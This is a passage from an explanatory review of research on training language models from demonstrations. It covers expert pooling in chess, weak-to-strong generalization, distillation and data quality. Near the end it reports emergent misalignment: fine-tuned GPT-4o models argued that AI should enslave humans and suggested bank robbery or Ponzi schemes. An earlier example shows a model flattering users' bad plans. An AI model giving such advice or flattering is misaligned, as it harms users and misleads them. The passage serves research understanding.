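Written answers add a complication because a language model chooses its answer word by word, and good advice can start in many ways. Suppose 60 per cent of writers give good advice about nosebleeds, with a third of them starting with "Lean", a third with "Pinch" and a third with "Sit". The other 40 per cent all start with "Tilt". Each good opening has probability 0.2 and "Tilt" has 0.4, so a learner that picks the most likely opening starts with "Tilt" and goes on to give the minority's bad advice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the most likely output is good. Asking all writers to follow one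 format would make it rarer for good answers to be split between openings in this way.

### Chess models and their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. Their data came from Lichess, a free chess site whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models were never given a board or the rules, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

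At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. (Another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000-cap model.) Even 1450 is a large improvement on the cap of 1000, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93 per cent in games between them. The models passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

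Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In 100 games against the weakest Stockfish, lowering the temperature from one to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by over five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak players playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common one, and a learner that always picks the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

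The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the moves in its training games were not diverse enough. They measured the entropy of the moves played in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, scaled so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means every legal move is equally common. Average entropy fell as the cap rose. In their view, a 1000-rated player is rather like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 is different because better players tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

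That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There are only three datasets, and the entropy measure mostly covers openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. Entropy also measures how much players disagree, not whether their mistakes cancel out. The two successful models reached only about the level that the third failed to exceed, which would also happen if a model of this size, playing without a board, could not get much beyond 1500 on any data. Training a larger model on the same three datasets would help distinguish the two explanations.

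The researchers also ran several pretrained language models on a reading-comprehension test and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. This is evidence that low temperature helps, but it doesn't show that a model outperformed its experts, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote the pretraining text would have done on that test.

Zhang and colleagues write that the effect removes errors but offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. In their theory, the winning answer is always one that some expert already gives.

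The same effect had appeared in an earlier chess project, Maia, a set of nine models trained on games by players at different levels. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays better than the players it copied. They compared the model trained on 1100-rated players to a committee, in which the members' idiosyncratic mistakes average out. Lichess has listed that model with a rating of 1582 in classical (slow) games.

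### Knowledge spread across experts

Nobody can list exactly what each chess player knows, so *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an invented world with about 25,000 fictional people, places and things and 54,500 facts about them, such as who governs a place. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. To give an expert a false belief, the researchers replaced one name in a fact with another of the same type, such as one country with another. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs. Its pretraining could not help, because none of the names existed before the experiment.

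They distinguish three ways a learner can beat the experts, one of which is denoising, the voting described above. In their test of denoising, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The learner got over 80 per cent of the facts right near temperature zero, but stayed close to 20 per cent at temperature one.

Each expert's false beliefs were fixed, so the errors were systematic, but they behaved like noise in the pooled dataset because each expert believed something different. The number of experts therefore matters a great deal. With only five, about a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them. With 100, about 20 know any given fact, and the other 80 disagree with one another about it. A developer gains more from hiring another expert than from asking the current ones for more answers.

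The next route, selection, works even at temperature one, but it relies on experts writing more about what they know. Suppose a nurse is right on 90 per cent of medical questions and 30 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 90 per cent of the answers in their own field, a model that perfectly copies their combined answers is right 84 per cent of the time. That falls to 60 per cent if each writes half the answers in both fields, and to 36 per cent if each writes 90 per cent of the answers in the other's field. The averaging argument of Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here, because they assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

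For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues give the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r_a(x) is a's expected reward on question x and g_a(x) is the share of demonstrations on that question that come from a. In words, whoever is better at a question must, on the whole, also write more of the answers to it. This is necessary but not sufficient. If a is right 90 per cent of the time on everything, b is right 50 per cent of the time, and a writes 80 per cent of the answers, the condition holds, but a copy at temperature one is right only 82 per cent of the time.

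In the tests of selection, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, in clusters of related ones. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert never wrote about clusters it knew nothing about, and at 0.8 it wrote down a fifth of the facts it came across in those clusters. With enough experts, the learner reached near-perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, and accuracy rose with α. The tests are better evidence about specialisation than about shared errors, because the paper describes no step that gives different experts the same false belief. It nevertheless presents selection as the answer to misconceptions that non-experts share.

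Specialisation can be a weakness on conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and partisan politics, where, as Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the people who talk most may be the least accurate. He also notes that fine-tuning makes a model more like its paid raters, who are not experts, and this may make it worse at using specialist knowledge.

How developers assign prompts also matters. On the open web, people choose what to write about, so doctors write much of the medical text. Assigning prompts at random removes this advantage and restores the averaging ceiling. Developers can easily regain the advantage by sending medical prompts to the nurse.

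The last route, generalisation, covers questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another which award that writer won. To test whether a learner could combine such facts, Abreu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that crossed between experts, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a shortcut that always names the most common award. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's accuracy to 37 per cent. When the model wrote down the intermediate name before answering, its accuracy exceeded 60 per cent.

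This result goes a little beyond what Zhang and colleagues showed, since these answers appear nowhere in the demonstrations. However, the experts in this test never wrote anything false, so the test shows that a learner can connect correct facts from different people, but not that it can do so when many of their claims are false.

### Mistakes that most experts make

When experts' errors are correlated, extra experts add less than their number suggests. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how sharply the share of correct votes settles around its average. With n voters and a correlation of γ between them, a committee is worth

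$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters are worth about nine, and no committee is ever worth more than ten.

Correlation by itself only slows the approach to the right answer, but accuracy has a permanent limit if most experts are wrong on some questions. Suppose questions have two possible answers. On 90 per cent of them, experts are right 80 per cent of the time. On the other 10 per cent, a common misconception leaves them right only 30 per cent of the time. A single expert scores 75 per cent overall. As the number of experts grows, a learner that picks the answer experts are most likely to give approaches 90 per cent, but it gets every question in the difficult group wrong. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see a large improvement and miss the fall from 30 per cent to zero on those questions.

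Chess players share many mistakes. When a human makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single model that takes the players' ratings along with the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2's top-ranked move for the lowest-rated players is a blunder, meaning that it lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Choosing the most likely move in those positions keeps the mistake, so voting among weak players leaves many shared blunders in place. The researchers selected positions for this property, so the figure doesn't show how common such blunders are.

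Using models instead of people as experts may not make errors more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when different models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote missed many correct answers that were available in the group.

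Studies disagree about whether it helps to use models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right. Developers who mix teachers hoping to cancel their errors should therefore measure how much those errors overlap on their own task.

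### Mistakes that change what happens next

The success of pooling seems to contradict Sriraman and colleagues' proof that noise in recorded demonstrations does exponential harm. Pooling experts who were wrong about 80 per cent of the facts produced a learner that was right about more than 80 per cent of them, yet noise on only 20 per cent of the steps kept SFT from learning addition at all.

The main difference is that a mistake in a task with many steps affects the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that questions come from a fixed distribution, however badly the experts answer. That suits separate factual questions, since a wrong answer about burns doesn't affect the next person's question about nosebleeds. In a task with many steps, mistakes add wrong votes and also lead the experts away from the situations where a good learner would need their votes.

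The pooling proofs also assume unlimited data. They can still hold when a whole 500-step solution counts as a single answer, because the flawless solution can be more likely than any particular flawed one. But if each step has a 5 per cent chance of a slip, fewer than one solution in 100 billion is flawless, and no real dataset is large enough for the proofs to matter.

Chess lies between these cases. A blunder changes the position, but both players keep choosing sensible moves in the new one, so the rest of the game remains useful. In the addition test, everything after the first mistake was random.

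Even so, the theory does not cover everything the chess models did. CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, noted that the great majority of positions in real games occur only once. The model cannot count players' votes in such a position, so it has to generalise from similar ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the theory, which opens at around move 15, and found signs that their model represents similar positions in similar ways. Avoiding blunders also leads a model to positions that weak players seldom reach, where it has to generalise too. The experiment suggests that models can do this well enough to gain several hundred rating points, at least when they have a very large number of games to learn from.

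For language models, pooling should therefore work better on short answers to separate questions than on long chains of reasoning.

### A bias that most people share

Aligning a model by imitation involves questions on which people's mistakes are probably correlated. Suppose users describe a bad business plan, and 60 per cent of demonstrators praise it out of politeness while 40 per cent point out the flaw. At temperature one, the learner flatters six users in ten. Near temperature zero it flatters all of them, so a habit that only some demonstrators had becomes a fixed property of the model. Recruiting another thousand demonstrators from the same population would only reproduce the habit. Reviewers from that population might also approve of the flattering answers, in which case their approval would be weak evidence that the answers are good.

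Some questions have no right answer that a vote could recover. If 55 per cent of writers favour one side of a moral dispute and 45 per cent the other, the most likely answer is always the majority's. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer wants the model to represent. The theorems about beating the best expert don't help settle this, because they assume the reward is already defined.

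When a question has a right answer, a developer needs to know more than how many people gave each answer. Skill ratings can help, as the chess model Maia-2 shows. Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which raising the rating given to the model changes its top move from a blunder to the best move. The blunder is popular among weak players, but the model has also learned from strong ones, and the ratings let it distinguish the two groups. Demonstrations for language models rarely come with ratings of their writers, so some methods try to estimate each expert's skill from the data.

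Jiao and colleagues also found that the model still had the knowledge needed for the better move when it imitated weak players. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in its internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy, almost regardless of the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14 to 83 per cent. A model that reproduces a common human mistake may therefore need much less correction than its behaviour suggests. But the retraining used the best moves as targets, which a vote among the weak players would not have supplied.

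## Experiments on the gap between teacher and learner

The chess model Maia-2 had the knowledge to avoid many of the blunders it copied. A language model may likewise have more knowledge than its demonstrations show, or much less. Most experiments on this gap use another model as the teacher, so that researchers can choose how much more or less capable it is than the learner. The results suggest that the same demonstration can help one learner and mislead another.

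### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama (7 and 13 billion). Their demonstrations included about 50,000 conversations users had posted online and 27,000 answers from a research dataset. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

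About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70 per cent of the models' answers to be at least as good. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse, and more imitation data did not help.

What the models had learned was how ChatGPT writes. The last column below compares one ChatGPT answer with another, which gives a rough ceiling.

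| Measure | Llama before | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

One imitation model's answer about two machine-learning algorithms followed ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors. Using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends, so replacing the crowd workers with a model would not alone have solved the problem.

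Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the benchmark Natural Questions, and trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama on those alone. Its score on the benchmark rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on broad conversations had lowered the score to 15. A weaker learner can therefore close much of the gap in one area if the demonstrations concentrate on it. The researchers argue that doing this in every area would take a dataset closer in size to the pretraining text, and that improving the base model is more promising.

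The imitation models also became less toxic, because they picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining certain requests. Polite refusal is largely a matter of style, which is what these small models could copy.

### A thousand demonstrations

The same month, a team led by Meta took the opposite approach, using a larger learner and very few demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online sources (Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction), wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all followed the style of a helpful assistant.

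Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 prompts. In 43 per cent of cases they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65 per cent at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also had reward training. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 model-written demonstrations.

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

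- For quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored about half a point higher.
- For diversity, they compared Stack Exchange with wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt asks how to do something. Stack Exchange scored significantly higher.
- For quantity, they increased the filtered set up to sixteen-fold, and the grade stayed flat.

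The quality test is weaker evidence about competence than it looks. The filter kept answers that readers had voted up, but it also removed short answers, very long ones and those written in the first person, so correctness may have contributed little to the half-point difference. In addition, a model graded the answers for helpfulness, a method that had failed to reveal the errors of models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

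Adding a few examples had a large effect where the original thousand had a gap in coverage. LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when researchers tested it on them. After they added 30 such conversations to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46. A few examples were less effective for safety. With only 13 demonstrations of refusing or partly refusing a request, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit, as with a user who wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food.

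### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, the people writing demonstrations don't need to know everything the model should know. They mainly have to show it what kind of answer to give.

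*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The specialised models were far more accurate. Yet when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers, it preferred those of the LIMA-trained model, even though many were wrong. Training on LIMA's well-formatted examples had produced pleasing answers without drawing out all the mathematics the model could do.

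Part of the dispute was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with parameters θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

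This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, changes to the parameters, or demonstrations for further training. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest length. The researchers kept their program short by compressing the demonstrations with the model. A word to which the model gives probability p then takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the fine-tuning loss in different units. In the earlier example about France, "Paris" at a probability of 0.80 would take 0.3 bits and "Lyon" at 0.01 would take 6.6.

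Without adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. Because 545 bytes is too little to encode the arithmetic these problems require, nearly all of the skill must have come from pretraining.

The amount of information needed to draw out a model's performance can depend greatly on the target score, which helps to explain the earlier disagreement. Olmo 3 reached a respectable 78.4 per cent with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. But SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score.

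The restated hypothesis is about the amount of information and doesn't address whether that information has to be correct. A few hundred bytes could also make a model careless.

### Facts the learner does not know

If fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model has already learned, a demonstration containing a fact it hasn't learned is a problem. Suppose a writer correctly names the mayors of 100 small towns, and the model has already learned 60 of the names. It can't infer the other 40 from the prompt or from what it has learned. It can memorise them one by one, but all 100 demonstrations share the pattern of confidently stating a name. When asked about another town, the model may well state a name confidently even if it hasn't learned who the mayor is. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations.

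Gudibande and colleagues make this argument, following John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, and conclude that developers may want to avoid introducing new knowledge in fine-tuning. In this respect a more knowledgeable expert is worse, because more of what they write will be new to the learner. A writer who answers "I don't know" to questions the model could answer would also do harm, by training it to withhold information it has. In both cases the right demonstration depends on the learner's knowledge, which the writer usually cannot see.

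Their experiments support this only indirectly. Llama's factual accuracy fell after training on ChatGPT's conversations, as expected under this argument, but the researchers attribute such losses to the mismatch between chatty training data and terse benchmarks. Training on the 6,000 factual answers raised accuracy, although some of those facts were presumably new to Llama. This doesn't refute the argument, because accuracy counts only right answers. A model can score higher and also give more false answers where it would previously have expressed uncertainty. A direct test has to sort the facts by whether the learner could already recall them before training, and measure false answers separately.

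### Learners stronger than their teacher

People who supervise a model more capable than themselves face the opposite gap. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute for that situation at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

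$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 50 per cent. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of zero. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same comparison.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks with two possible answers per question, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

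| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

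In nearly every setting the student beat its teacher. The extra loss term strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Results were least encouraging on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots.

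A student trained to copy its teacher can surpass the teacher because it never copies perfectly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student should reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. With limited data, the student tends to learn whatever its pretraining makes easy, which is often the task itself.

The students learned some of their teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and its student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, they must agree on some wrong answers, and the researchers saw this pattern in all three tasks. Larger students copied fewer of the errors. But when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points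 to the PGR on the language benchmarks. Finding that moment requires correct answers, which a developer in this position may not have.

It is unclear whether a wider gap helps or hurts in general. On the language benchmarks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess they recovered less, and *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) by image classifiers also fell steadily as the gap widened.

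### Gain through disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proposed an explanation in 2024 that links the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write the common form of such results as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}}\;\le\;\text{Error}_{\text{teacher}}-(\text{Misfit}-\epsilon)$$

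Misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's, and ε is a remainder that must be small for the inequality to be useful.

In the simplest case, the student's improvement over the teacher equals its misfit to the teacher, by Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose a teacher estimates patients' risk of a disease and makes two unrelated kinds of error. It overestimates the risk for older patients, an error of size 3 that the student can easily represent. It also makes an irregular pattern of errors, of size 4, that no setting of the student's parameters can reproduce. The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A student that fits the teacher as closely as it can copies only the first error, so its squared error is 9. The squared difference between student and teacher is 16, which equals the reduction in squared error.

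Disagreement does not help by itself. An untrained student disagrees with its teacher a great deal, but its ε is also large. In the original proof, ε is zero if the student is the closest possible fit to its teacher, the student can represent the correct rule, and it can also represent any blend of two rules it can represent. Neural network classifiers generally violate the last condition.

Xu and colleagues drop the last two conditions by averaging over the randomness in training both models. In their version, ε is zero when the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student. This resembles pooling many experts, since errors peculiar to one teacher cancel out in the average. They prove that a large enough student achieves this match for one kind of regression. For ordinary networks, they suggest training on several teachers or making the student's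 predictions more decisive, much as Burns and colleagues' extra loss term does.

### Which errors the student inherits

More labels from a weak teacher can make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show this for linear regression, even when teacher and student are the same kind of model. If the teacher's rule has 1,000 unknown coefficients, 1,000 labelled examples are enough to determine it completely, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer examples, the student can't copy everything, and what it misses may be mostly noise. With too few, it also misses the useful part. They calculate the range in between where the student outperforms the teacher.

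The range depends on the noise and the structure of the data, and it also changes when the student is larger than its teacher. If the student is large enough, more labels do no harm in some cases. The results are for simple models, but they fit Burns and colleagues' observation that students got worse with prolonged training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from bounds on the student's error and adds that the teacher's confidence should match how often it is right.

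Pretraining affects which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student picks up. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that pretraining has narrowed to a small set of features relevant to a task. It proves that a weak teacher's labels can guide the network to the right feature, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of this set rather than on all possible inputs. The teacher's error still limits how precisely the student can learn. This supports the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, although the proof assumes that the pretrained network is neatly divided by task, and the experiments use synthetic data.

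For a developer choosing between teachers, the awkward consequence is that the most accurate one may not be the best. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students and squared error. In the basic case, a student's error is whatever it would have had with correct labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. With invented numbers, and a student that would make no errors if its labels were correct:

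| Teacher | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Teacher's total | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Teacher B is twice as accurate, but its student's error is four times as large. In simulation, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, but only 0.34 when errors were structured. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

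A developer can't tell which teacher to use from the teachers' answers alone. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but in which the best weighting of the same two teachers is reversed. A modest number of correct labels can resolve this. In their setting, that number depends on how many teachers the developer is choosing among, not on the student's size. All their experiments are synthetic, so they leave open how often accuracy misleads developers in practice.

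The same reasoning suggests caution about using small models to stand in for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easy to copy. A larger model may find it hard to reproduce a small model's odd mistakes, whereas a common human mistake, such as advising people to tilt their head back for a nosebleed, has presumably appeared in pretraining text many times. Human supervisors could therefore be more accurate than a small model and still pass on more of their errors.

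### Matching a teacher to its student

Accuracy can also be misleading when the teacher is the stronger model. Two studies from 2026 tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student has written. Both used mathematics problems and small models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with no further training. Before distillation, it averaged 4.5 per cent on seven benchmarks. Its teachers were two Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table gives the student's average after plain distillation and after two variants that limit the effect of extreme scores from the teacher.

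| Teacher | Teacher's own average | Plain | Scores capped | Scores compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The stronger teacher produced the weaker student in all three comparisons, though two of the differences are small. The paper's results table gives the student between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition, but its text describes a worse failure, with the student stuck near 2 per cent.

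Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how the teacher scores the student's attempts. A useful teacher gives higher probabilities, relative to the student's own, to the words of correct solutions than to those of incorrect ones. The 4-billion-parameter teacher did the reverse for this student throughout training. The smaller teacher also did so at first, but later favored the correct solutions. With a student that had already been through post-training, the stronger teacher instead did better, by about one percentage point on average over four competitions.

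Even good teaching mostly brought out ability the model already had. When the researchers allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model performed nearly as well as the distilled models. Distillation had mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a correct solution, which fits the view of fine-tuning behind the superficial alignment hypothesis.

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared five teachers for each of two students. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics competitions.

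| Teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B | Gain | Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 11.0 | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 15.3 |
| JustRL-1.5B | 8.1 | Qwen3-4B-Code-1200 | 8.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.5 | Qwen3-8B-GRPO-MATH | 5.1 |
| Light-R1-7B | 0.7 | Qwen3-8B | 2.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.2 | Qwen3-4B | 0.5 |

For the Qwen student, the teachers' own scores predicted the order of the gains perfectly. For the other student, the rank correlation was −0.60, so higher-scoring teachers tended to produce smaller gains. A developer who picked the highest-scoring teacher for that student would have chosen Skywork-OR1-7B and given up 7.5 points. Teacher size predicted the gains poorly for both students.

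Yang and colleagues propose a different predictor. They measure how closely the student's and teacher's uncertainty about the next word rise and fall together as the student writes a solution. The less closely the two matched before training, the more the student gained, and the measure ranked the teachers in exactly the right order for both students. They suggest that a teacher whose uncertainty differs from the student's can show the student where to keep several lines of reasoning open. The result is promising, but it rests on only ten student-teacher pairs, four of which also appear in the experiments that introduced the measure.

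The finding also seems to conflict with a simple rule that teacher and student should be alike. Wang and colleagues found that a large mismatch can make a teacher's scores misleading, while Yang and colleagues found that one kind of mismatch is what the student learns from. The two findings are compatible if the student needs a teacher that differs from it in ways that favour correct solutions.

The student improved about equally whether or not the teacher could solve the training problems. Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen student on 7,000 problems its best teacher had answered correctly and, separately, on 7,000 the teacher had got wrong. The student's average rose from 13.0 to 26.4 per cent with the first set and to 26.7 with the second. The teacher only scores the student's attempts, and its scores can be sound even on a problem it fails to solve.

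## Experiments that mix harmful or wrong answers into the training set

The weak teachers in those experiments made mistakes because they were small models. Other researchers deliberately put known proportions of bad answers into a training set to see how high the proportion can go before the model gets worse. Bad answers can harm a model in two ways, and a test for one can miss the other. A model fine-tuned on tax advice that is partly false may give worse tax advice, which is a loss of skill. It may also start to behave badly in fields the training set didn't cover, for instance by encouraging a user who is short of money to commit fraud.

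### Harm outside the training field

Betley and colleagues discovered the second kind of failure and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), whose title is now the usual name for the effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. They report that the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, and gave malicious advice, in conversations unrelated to programming.

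The same insecure code had no such effect in the tests when the requests gave a harmless reason for it, such as a security class. What a model learns from bad answers therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on how many there are.

The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of about 20 per cent misaligned answers comes from eight questions the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance.

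In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, when a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers did not produce misalignment.

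Training can make 6,000 wrong answers more probable in two ways. The model can learn each error separately, or it can become more inclined to write like a character who gives bad advice, which raises the probability of all the wrong answers at once. Pretraining text contains many such characters. The second way would explain why training on bad advice about brakes can lead a model to suggest bank robbery.

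Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second route in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many separate features. They call the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

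This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, because if fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviors a model already has, bad demonstrations can select bad behaviors.

### How much bad data it takes

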